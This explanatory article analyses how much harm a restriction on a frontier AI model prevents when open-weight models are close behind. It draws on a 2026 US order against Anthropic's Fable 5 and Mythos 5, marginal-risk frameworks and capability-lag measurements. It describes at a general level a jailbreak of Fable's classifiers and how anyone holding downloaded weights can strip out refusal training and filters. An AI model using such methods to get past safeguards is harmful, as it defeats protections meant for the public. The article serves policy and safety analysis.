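# Estimating the harm prevented by restricting a frontier AI model when open models are close behind

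## The question and the 2026 restrictions that raised it

AI developers, and occasionally governments, limit access to a powerful AI model when they fear it could help people break into computer systems or make biological weapons. How much harm such a limit prevents depends on both what the model can do and what attackers can use instead. An attacker who loses access to one model may turn to another company's model, one that anyone can download for free, or a search engine. If the replacement is nearly as good, the limit hinders the attacker little. The question became practical in June 2026, when the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models. Four days later, the Chinese company Z.ai released a strong model that anyone could download.

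### Open and closed models

A large AI model is stored as a file of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that its developer sets during training. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on servers it controls, and users send requests to the model over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone can download, run and modify it.

Developers' safeguards against misuse include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring usage and banning accounts. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes filters called classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check a conversation as it happens and block the response when a request looks like a harmful hacking task.

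Nearly all of these safeguards depend on the developer controlling access to the model. The filters are separate programs, so someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines can leave them out. Nobody monitors the requests, and there is no account to close. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, so it is included in the download, but anyone who has the weights can undo it with further training.

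A developer cannot take back an open-weight model after releasing it. Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 pm on 12 June (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026) and had taken both models offline by 10 pm (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). Z.ai could not do the same with GLM-5.2, the open-weight model it released that month, because other people's copies would keep working even if Z.ai deleted its own. The model is a 1.51-terabyte download under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and redistribute it (Willison, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, 2026). By 2 July the chipmaker NVIDIA was offering GLM-5.2 on its own service (NVIDIA, *GLM-5.2*, 2026).

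GLM-5.2's size makes misuse somewhat harder. It has 753 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so most people would rent access from a hosting company, which can add filters. But a group that can pay for its own servers can run the model without those filters.

### Uplift, baselines and substitutes

Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that comes from using a given AI model. Suppose, by analogy, that a hardware shop stops selling bolt cutters because thieves use them on bicycle locks. If a thief manages to steal a locked bicycle in 1% of attempts with his bare hands and 60% with bolt cutters, the uplift from the cutters is 59 percentage points.

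An uplift figure means little without its baseline, the tools the person has anyway. If the shop next door sells hacksaws, a thief who can't get the cutters can use a hacksaw as a substitute. If he succeeds 50 times in 100 with the hacksaw, the cutters add only 10 percentage points. This smaller figure is the marginal uplift, the uplift measured against the best available substitute, and it is the one that matters in deciding whether to keep the cutters off the shelf.

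If the shop next door will not stock hacksaws until spring, the ban lowers the thief's chances by 59 percentage points until then and by 10 points afterward. For AI models, the corresponding delay is the capability lag, the time between a closed model first reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model reaching it. The harm prevented by a restriction is the expected harm if the model were freely available, minus the expected harm with the restriction in place. The ban also affects cyclists who need bolt cutters because they have lost their keys.

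### Ways of restricting a model

The simplest course is for the developer to withhold the model and use it only internally. Outsiders then cannot misuse it unless they steal the weights, but outsiders who defend computer systems cannot use it either.

Under vetted access, the developer opens the model to organisations whose identity and purpose it has checked. Security teams can then find and repair flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that the leading developers were converging on this strategy and that it lets AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. The strategy is only as effective as the vetting, and each new partner is another place where access could leak.

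A government order takes the choice away from the developer. Officials decide who loses access, and the company faces penalties if it disobeys.

Anthropic's releases of June 2026 do not fit neatly under any of these headings. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable to the public with heavy safeguards and gave Mythos, which has fewer, to a small number of vetted partners. The safeguards were meant to keep the public from using the model's most dangerous hacking abilities, and the dispute with the government began over whether the safeguards would work.

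### From April to July 2026

Anthropic announced an earlier model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April and limited it to selected partners in a programme named Project Glasswing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the company's reasons. Using the model, Anthropic staff had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser. In one test, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks from a set of Firefox flaws, while an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts. Engineers with no formal security training set Mythos Preview to work overnight and had a working attack by morning. More than 99% of the flaws the staff had found were still unpatched, and Carlini and colleagues wanted defenders to begin securing the most important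 systems before comparable models became widely available.

Glasswing began with 12 launch partners and soon added about 40 more US software companies. When Anthropic extended it to about 150 more organisations, it forecast that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and that these companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* quotes the forecast.

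On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable when they found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon notified Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else and, at their suggestion, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the same day, 11 June. On 12 June officials demanded that Anthropic fix the problem or withdraw the models. A source familiar with the company said the officials gave it 90 minutes.

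Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Z.ai gave its paying subscribers access to GLM-5.2 on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June. Its release notes, quoted in SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2*, advertised "no regional limits". The US order did not apply to GLM-5.2, and foreigners who had just lost access to Fable could download it. Whether GLM-5.2 was a substitute for Mythos 5 depends on what attackers could do with it, not just on when it was released.

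The government then eased the restrictions in stages. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick sent a letter allowing more than 100 US companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again, but that the letter did not cover Fable. That day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of government-approved partners. The government lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and public access to Fable returned on 1 July, a little under three weeks after the shutdown. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

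As of December 2026, paying subscribers and developers can use the current version, Fable 5.2, with its cybersecurity and biology safeguards on. Mythos 5.2 is again the same model with fewer safeguards, and organisations doing security or biomedical work must apply for access through a verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone with the hardware can still run GLM-5.2.

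### The legal basis of the order

Lutnick acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence for particular transactions. The Commerce Department has fairly regularly sent exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment such letters about specific customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

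Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

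The law firm saw difficulties with both. The department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the code or technology behind it, is not an export, and customers use closed models remotely. Congress was still considering a bill to extend the department's powers to remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked them. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

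### What each side argued

The government did not publish the letter, so its case is known mainly from reporters who saw copies and from accounts of private calls. Bloomberg's report, in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), said that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters, in Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), reported that he cited the danger of military-intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere deploying the models. Both reports can be right if Lutnick named the risk, as the regulation requires, but left out the evidence for it. Anthropic also complained that the letter contained no specifics.

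On the calls, officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking capabilities. They seem to have worried as much about future jailbreaks, because Amazon's report convinced them that ones reaching the model's full abilities were close, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. They had also begun to distrust the vetting of partners. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a partner list that the administration had already approved, and officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms firm, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that it promptly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. Anthropic had not played down the dangers of its models either, and a security researcher quoted by Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*, said that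 a firm that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it said Amazon's technique had unblocked only requests within that margin, which were for routine defensive work. It added that less capable models had found the same flaws in its own tests. It conceded that no developer can make a model immune to every jailbreak, and that somebody would probably find a broad one eventually. But it argued that no company could launch a model if one narrow bypass were enough to justify a recall. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

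The two arguments address partly different questions. Anthropic compared what the bypass yielded with what other models yield, and on that comparison the marginal uplift was close to zero. The officials were considering all the capabilities behind the safeguards, and Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5 supports their concern. The company rates it above every other model, and above all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting flaws. The order also covered Mythos 5 itself, which relied more on vetting than on filters, so a test of one hole in Fable's filters has little bearing on that part of the order. Neither side publicly estimated how much further an attacker would get with the full model than with the next best alternative.

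On 18 June, four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether the capability of concern was unique to one model or shared by others still in public use, including open-weight ones (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Their question leads to a harder one about any restriction of this kind: how much harm did it prevent, given the other models available?

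## What a regulator has to compare

In June 2026, members of Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the capability that worried him was unique to one model. The answer alone would not have told them what the order achieved, because two models with the same capability can differ in how often they help an attacker succeed, attackers differ in which models they can get, and the substitutes keep improving. A regulator therefore has to add up the harm prevented across different kinds of attacker and over time.

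### The formula

Start by sorting would-be attackers into groups with similar skills, money and aims, such as ransomware gangs, state hacking units and lone individuals. For each group, in each month that the restriction lasts, multiply four quantities, then add up the results for all groups and months:

Harm prevented = sum of A × U × (R − S) × L

A is the number of attacks the group would attempt that month if the model were freely available. It includes attempts by people who would try only because the model made an attack look feasible. Their chance of success under the restriction is counted as zero.

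U is the share of those attempts in which the attacker would have used the restricted model and the restriction keeps him from using it. It excludes attempts by attackers who prefer another tool or who get access anyway through a stolen account or a careless partner.

R is the chance that an attempt succeeds with the restricted model, and S is the chance with the best substitute. The difference between them is the marginal uplift.

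L is the average loss from a successful attack, in money or lives. If the restricted model would also make successful attacks more damaging, the assessor needs a separate loss figure for each model.

Suppose a group would make 1,000 attempts in a year, 40% of them with the restricted model. An attempt succeeds 30% of the time with that model and 20% of the time with the best substitute, and each success costs the victims $1 million. The restriction then prevents 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.1 × $1 million, or $40 million of harm a year. (These figures are invented; a later section works out an estimate from evidence.)

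This is ordinary risk analysis. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes it as mapping the routes from hazard to harm, then estimating how likely and how severe each one is. Sorting attackers into groups matters because rare attackers can account for most of the added harm, which an average over all attackers would hide. For example, one group might try once in ten years to cause a $100 billion disaster. If the model raises its chance of success by one percentage point over the substitute, that group alone adds an expected $100 million in harm a year, more than the busy group above.

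R and S also depend on defenders. If the model is freely available, the people who protect computer systems can use it too, and they may fix vulnerabilities before anyone exploits them. R − S can then be negative, which means the restriction causes harm. R − S also excludes what honest users lose when they can't use the model, so a regulator has to weigh that loss separately.

### How the baseline changes the answer

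S depends on the baseline, meaning what the assessor assumes attackers would use instead of the restricted model. The table varies only this baseline. The hypothetical group is the same as above, with 400 affected attempts a year and a 30% success rate with the restricted model. The last column assumes that the developer releases the model with safeguards that block three in four attackers, who then use the baseline tool.

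| Baseline | Success with the baseline tool | Harm prevented per year, model without safeguards | Harm prevented per year, model with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI and no web search | 4% | $104 million | $26 million |
| Web search | 6% | $96 million | $24 million |
| Another company's closed model, with its safeguards | 10% | $80 million | $20 million |
| Best open-weight model | 20% | $40 million | $10 million |

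The estimated value of the same restriction on the same model is ten times as large in the top row's third column as in the bottom row's fourth. Two assessors could differ by that much without either making a measurement error.

For a group that can run the best open-weight model, only the bottom row gives the harm prevented, because an attacker who loses one tool will switch to the next best one. The higher rows show how much AI as a whole has changed the danger. The right row can differ between groups. A lone amateur who cannot afford the servers for GLM-5.2 may have to choose between a hosting company's filtered copy and a rival's closed model, and S is lower for him.

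### Why the safeguards belong in the comparison

Without the restriction, the developer would still have released the model with its safeguards. An attacker blocked by those safeguards gains nothing from the model. If a fraction b of attackers get past them, the marginal uplift is therefore b times the gap between the unprotected model and the substitute. In the table, b is a quarter, so the last column is a quarter of the one before it.

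Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that assessors can judge a closed model as its provider runs it, with refusal training and monitoring in place, but should judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it after further training. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2. By this standard, a regulator in June 2026 should have compared Fable 5 behind its classifiers to GLM-5.2 with its safeguards removed.

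The order against Anthropic covered two releases, which need separate calculations. Many attackers could reach Fable, but b was small. Attackers using Mythos 5 would have met far fewer filters, but few could reach it.

The value of b can rise suddenly, because a single jailbreak that spreads online could bring it close to 1 for everybody until the developer finds a fix. The officials who worried about future jailbreaks were in effect worried about b, but Anthropic replied that the known jailbreak yielded nothing new, which is a claim about R − S.

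### The 2024 marginal-risk framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known procedure for this kind of comparison, though it considers releasing an open-weight model rather than restricting a frontier one. The six-step procedure assesses marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what society already faces from closed models and older technology such as web search. The paper tries out the procedure on software that automatically finds flaws in other software.

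1. Identify the threat: what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, and who that someone is. For flaw-finding, the attackers range from lone hackers to states.
2. Establish the risk that exists without open-weight models. Attackers had used automated flaw-finding tools for years, and the better-funded ones used them most.
3. Establish the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools on their own code, build protection in layers so that one flaw is not fatal, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
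4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated flaw-finding with an open-weight model. They also doubted that the developer of a closed model could reliably spot such misuse, since an honest tester makes the same requests as a thief.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the added risk. Language models were already helping defenders test more code and explain suspicious files.
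6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The main one here was that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk for finding software flaws was low. The same six steps gave the opposite result for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open-weight image models can be tailored to depict a particular person, they run on a laptop or a phone, and there is no practical way to withdraw them. Kapoor and colleagues also scored seven earlier studies of misuse against the framework and found the analysis incomplete in six. They judged those studies insufficient on their own to show that open-weight models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong.

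The steps supply most of what the formula needs. The first sorts the attackers into groups, the second and third give S, the fourth gives R − S, and the fifth concerns how the terms will change over time. The sixth should turn each figure into a range. The framework does not produce a number, and Kapoor and colleagues warned that it cannot by itself determine whether to release a model, because it does not weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

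The February 2024 finding about detecting software flaws is a poor guide to the current risk, given Mythos Preview's results two years later. Its underlying assumption, that defenders have better tools than attackers, is still useful as a condition that has to be met. Project Glasswing tried to meet it, at least for a while.

### How the US government used the idea

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, defined marginal risk in the *Background* chapter of a July 2024 report, requested by President Biden, on open-weight models. Under its definition, a risk is marginal only if it meets three conditions. It must be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It must be greater than the risk from smaller AI models and from technology such as search engines. And because regulation cannot recall models that people have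 already downloaded, it must come from future open-weight models and add to the risk from those already downloaded.

The third test is harder for late restrictions to pass, because once a model like GLM-5.2 is out, only what the next model adds to it counts.

NTIA's definition compares an open-weight model with closed ones, and the question about Fable reverses that comparison. The developer of an open-weight model can point out that closed models already do the same thing, and the developer of a closed model can point to the open-weight one. Each is right about its own marginal risk, but a careless regulator who accepted both arguments would never restrict either model. NTIA anticipated part of this problem, warning that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, and that the government should manage the risks of both kinds.

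In its *Recommendations* chapter, NTIA concluded that the evidence available in 2024 was insufficient either to justify restricting open weights at the time or to rule out restrictions permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act when marginal risks substantially outweigh marginal benefits. It also asked officials to track the capability lag between closed and open models, which it called the policymaking runway, and to use closed models as an early warning of what open ones could soon do.

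In *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA gave no numbers for the marginal risks and benefits, which it called extremely difficult to quantify even with a perfect forecast of the models' performance. It also recognised that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the evidence that would justify holding back a model might appear only after its release.

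### Company policies that look to competitors

Developers make the same comparison about their own models, and some have written it into their safety policies. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) reviewed these policies in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit. Thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025, and at least six measured risk partly against competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

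Anthropic's clause began in 2023 as an exception for an extreme emergency. A much broader version from October 2024 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic promised that if it did this, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025 with more conditions. Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival model exists and lacks comparable safeguards, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

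The argument for such clauses follows from the formula. If S has risen to equal R, strict safeguards on one model prevent almost nothing, and they cost money and annoy customers. Williams and colleagues accept that this is intuitively reasonable but doubt that a company can tell when it applies. Companies struggle to measure the capabilities of their own models, let alone a rival's, and a rival's advertising may exaggerate. Rivals also keep some safeguards confidential, so an outsider may think them weaker than they are. Overestimating a rival's capabilities and underestimating its safeguards both push a company towards lowering its own safeguards, as does commercial pressure.

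Even with perfect measurements, total misuse stays the same only if three conditions hold. Attackers must know that the rival model can help them. They must be able to switch to it cheaply, which they may not be able to do if it is an open-weight model that needs expensive hardware. And the two models together must be no more useful than either alone. Williams and colleagues think this last condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths and an attacker can use a different one for each part of a job. A regulator who sets S equal to R as soon as a comparable open-weight model appears is assuming that all three conditions hold.

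A regulator who assesses two developers' restrictions separately can correctly find that neither prevents harm on its own, yet miss the harm they would prevent together. Suppose the best open-weight model gives an attacker a 20% chance of success, and two companies each offer the public a closed model that would give him a 30% chance. Restricting only one closed model prevents no harm, because he can use the other. Restricting both leaves him with the open-weight model, which lowers his chance of success by 10 percentage points.

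Meta's policy of February 2025 treated a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model, so if two models could each enable the catastrophe, neither would count as critical. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who breathed asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have made him ill. Each mine owner can truthfully say that his own carelessness made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions hold all of them liable.

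Unlike a company, a government can restrict rival companies' models, at least within its own borders. It should therefore also estimate the harm prevented by restricting all the comparable models it can reach together. For the June order, that would have meant identifying the other closed models close to Mythos 5, then estimating the gap between that group and the open-weight models attackers could still use.

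### Capability gain in Anthropic's severity scale

After Fable returned in July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a proposed standard for jailbreaks that includes the same comparison. It rates how serious a jailbreak is for cybersecurity from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times worse than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could find it.

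If the first of these, which Anthropic calls capability gain, is zero, the jailbreak scores 0 however easy or widespread it is. Capability gain is the marginal uplift over the tools attackers already have. Those tools include comparable publicly released AI models, so the baseline changes as new models are released.

Anthropic illustrates the effect with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would have received a serious rating. A model that does the same thing today receives a 0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

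Anthropic applies a similar rule to what Fable will do for the public. It uses classifiers that are meant to block searches for flaws that other widely available models could not easily find. It counts searches that other models can already do as low-risk, but still blocks many of them as a safety margin. As open-weight models improve, more searches will move from the first category to the second, even if Anthropic doesn't change the rule.

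What attackers can already do is the right comparison for deciding how urgently to fix one jailbreak, although this criterion also suits a company that had just told the government that a jailbreak of its model revealed nothing new. But on a scale of this kind, many jailbreaks in a row can score zero while attackers grow steadily more capable.

### Many small steps

The main objection to using marginal risk is that small increases compound. If each of ten releases raises an attacker's chance of success by 5% relative to the release before, every developer can call its own step small, but the total increase is 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). An attacker who began with a 10% chance would end with 16.3%, though no single release added even 0.8 percentage points.

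Williams and colleagues call this the boiling-frog problem, and *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, calls it "risk creep". The post *marginal risk is bs*, on the forum LessWrong, points out that if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total goes up by about 10% a month. A developer whose next step looks too large can split it into two smaller ones. The post also argues that a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic is not morally excused because another laboratory is just as careless.

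Part of the objection does not apply, because restricting the tenth model leaves the first nine available. A regulator who wants to know what the restriction would achieve therefore has to compare the tenth model with the ninth. A reader of the post made a related point with a toy model of three developers racing to build an AI that could kill everyone. With all three in the race, the chance of disaster was 89%, and removing one lowered it by less than three percentage points, because the first developer alone accounted for most of the danger. One developer's restraint may therefore achieve little alone, but that does not make an 89% chance of disaster acceptable.

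The steps also don't necessarily add up. The 63% figure holds only if defences don't improve. If defenders cut the attacker's chances by 5% after each release, his chances end up slightly lower than they started. A regulator would need to measure whether defenders do keep pace, and can't learn this by comparing each model with the last one.

The most practical answer is to report a fixed baseline beside the moving one. The workshop paper *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It recommends that developers state which they use, since their policies are often unclear. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk before safeguards, and looked at competitors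 only when deciding which safeguards to require. In the example, the tenth developer would report an increase of 5% over the last release and 63% over the starting point. A regulator can use the 5% figure to help decide whether to restrict this model, and the 63% figure to help decide whether to spend more on defences or put the same limits on every developer.

A fixed baseline also makes gradual increases far easier to detect. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 58,000 people in each of its two groups to detect a rise from 10% to 10.5%, but only about 450 per group to detect a rise from 10% to 16.3%. Developers who test each model only against the previous one could honestly report ten times in a row that they had found no significant difference.

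The Frontier Model Forum says that relying on a fixed baseline alone would hold back careful developers while careless ones went ahead, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. Those are good reasons not to set every safeguard by the fixed baseline, but they don't justify leaving it out of the comparison. The LessWrong post mentions another option, a limit on how fast risk may rise, which would remove the advantage of raising risk in smaller steps. The limit would have to cover all developers together, or each new company would add to the total risk allowed.

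### When the evidence is thin

A regulator will often have to decide before anyone has good figures for R and S, and the outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof.

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues for permitting open models by default. It holds that a government should restrict a general-purpose technology only when it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce, and when the evidence for that risk reaches a minimum level of confidence. It argues that we would not accept limits on speech or electricity because of unproven dangers. It also treats safeguards inside a model as only one line of defence, since banks can block payments, security firms can fix flaws, and suppliers can control dangerous materials. If open models must always stay behind closed ones, the commentary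 warns, everyone else will have to rent essential tools from a few companies, which it calls digital feudalism. It proposes that outsiders test frontier models before release and that governments receive early notice.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues for precaution, though it presents this as a way to secure open innovation. It argues that developers should open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks. An open release cannot be undone, so waiting for clear proof of harm could be a serious mistake, and the absence of a catastrophe so far does not show that the models are safe. The paper proposes tiers in which most models would stay open, the more dangerous ones would go only to researchers with verified credentials, and some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

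The two sides agree on testing before release but disagree about what to do when the tests are inconclusive. In August 2025, the commentary relied on the claim that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That claim was hard to maintain for cyberattacks after Mythos Preview, but the commentary's case for requiring confident evidence does not depend on it. The precautionary argument is strongest where a mistake is permanent, so it applies much more to GLM-5.2 than to Fable. A closed model can still do damage before its developer withdraws it, but a regulator who allows one can change course later.

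Z.ai has since moved some way towards the tiered approach proposed by Tse and colleagues, in which developers test an open-weight model most intensively if it exceeds the best closed models, and more lightly the further it falls behind them. Tse and colleagues report that Z.ai let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the weights only once the safety evaluations were complete. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers and made it available for public download three days later.

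## How far behind open models are, and how the lag is measured

For an attacker who can run it, the best open-weight model sets S, and S rises each time somebody releases a better one. A regulator who restricts a closed model therefore needs to know how good the best open-weight model is now and how long open-weight models will take to match the restricted one. Evaluators usually report the gap as a capability lag in months. Most estimates come from the research institute Epoch AI, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their estimates range from 3 to 10 months, largely because the three organizations measured different things.

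### Putting models on one scale

Raw test scores are hard to compare over time. Evaluators stop using a test once the best models get nearly everything right, so a model from 2024 and one from 2026 may have few tests in common. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same exam results.

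CAISI treats models as the students. It gives each model i an ability, θᵢ, and each task j a difficulty, δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, with a higher chance on easier tasks and a lower chance on harder ones. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures. Two models that never took the same test can still be placed on one scale if other models took both tests. CAISI fitted its general scale to 35 models and 15 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) and made a separate scale for cyber. The method can also estimate missing results. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro attempted only part of one set of hacking puzzles, and CAISI estimated from that part that it would have solved 32% of the whole set.

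CAISI then stretches the scale so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, the same convention that chess ratings use. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For two models attempting the same task,

odds for the stronger model = odds for the weaker model × 10^(gap in points / 400)

A gap of 200 points multiplies the odds of success by the square root of ten, about 3.16. If the weaker model has a 50% chance of success, its odds are 1 and the stronger model's are 3.16, so the stronger model succeeds 3.16 / 4.16 of the time, or about 76%. If the weaker model has a 2% chance, its odds are 0.0204 and the stronger model's are 0.0645, a chance of about 6%.

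The same 200-point gap adds 26 percentage points to one attack's success rate and 4 to the other's, so a regulator can't work out R − S from an ability gap without knowing how hard the attack is. The 4-percentage-point increase may be at least as important, because it triples the number of successes and the attacks that nearly always fail may be the ones that would do the most harm.

The formula also assumes that one number describes a model's ability on every task the scale covers. CAISI's own results cast doubt on that assumption. GPT-5.5 solved more of the hacking puzzles than Mythos Preview (about 71% against 66%) but did much worse on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks. A combined score averages over such differences, which matter because an attacker usually needs a particular skill.

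### From scores to months

The simplest way to measure the lag is to find the closed model whose score the open-weight model has equalled, then subtract the closed model's release date from the open model's. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in general ability and with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was six months behind in general ability and a little over four months behind in cyber.

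Epoch AI measured the lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general scale that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. It counted the time between the two dates as that day's lag, and the daily lags averaged four months.

For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6 on 20 April with a score of 151.6. GPT-5 had scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, had scored 153.5. Going by the scores alone, closed models had passed Kimi's level five months earlier.

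Epoch's headline figure, an average lag of four months, allows for the margin of error in each score. Epoch redraws its benchmark results at random many times, recalculates the index each time, and counts the open-weight model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the redraws. If Epoch required the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag would be six months.

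The 5% rule gives open-weight models the benefit of the doubt, so an evaluator who ran fewer tests would find it harder to show that any closed model was better, and would report a shorter lag. Six months is the better figure for a regulator who wants the most likely value of S, while four months suits one who mainly wants to avoid overstating it.

Epoch's daily average also differs from CAISI's comparison of release dates. The lag drops on the day a new open-weight model appears, then grows by a day every day until the next one. If each open-weight model arrives four months behind the closed models and a new one comes every three months, the lag swings between four and seven months and averages five and a half. An evaluator who tests each model on its release day will always report four months.

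### The published estimates

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged by an average of three months since January 2023, or about 7 points on its index. In May 2026, its estimate was four months, or 8 points. Epoch called the later gap slightly larger, but the estimate varies by two months depending on the statistical rule, which is more than this one-month difference.

The general index covers mathematics, science and coding as well as anything an attacker might want. For cyber alone, the most detailed study is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding flaws, working out how a program operates without its source code, or breaking encryption. It graded the tasks by the person who could normally do them:

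- 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge
- 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years' experience
- 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten
- 8 suit an expert with more than ten

Each model had five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four levels as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens and using AISI's full set of 96 tasks did not change which closed models matched which open ones, so the result doesn't depend on the lower token limit. The evidence is weakest at the expert level, which has only eight tasks, so the difference between always solving and always failing one of them changes a model's score at that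 level by 12.5 percentage points.

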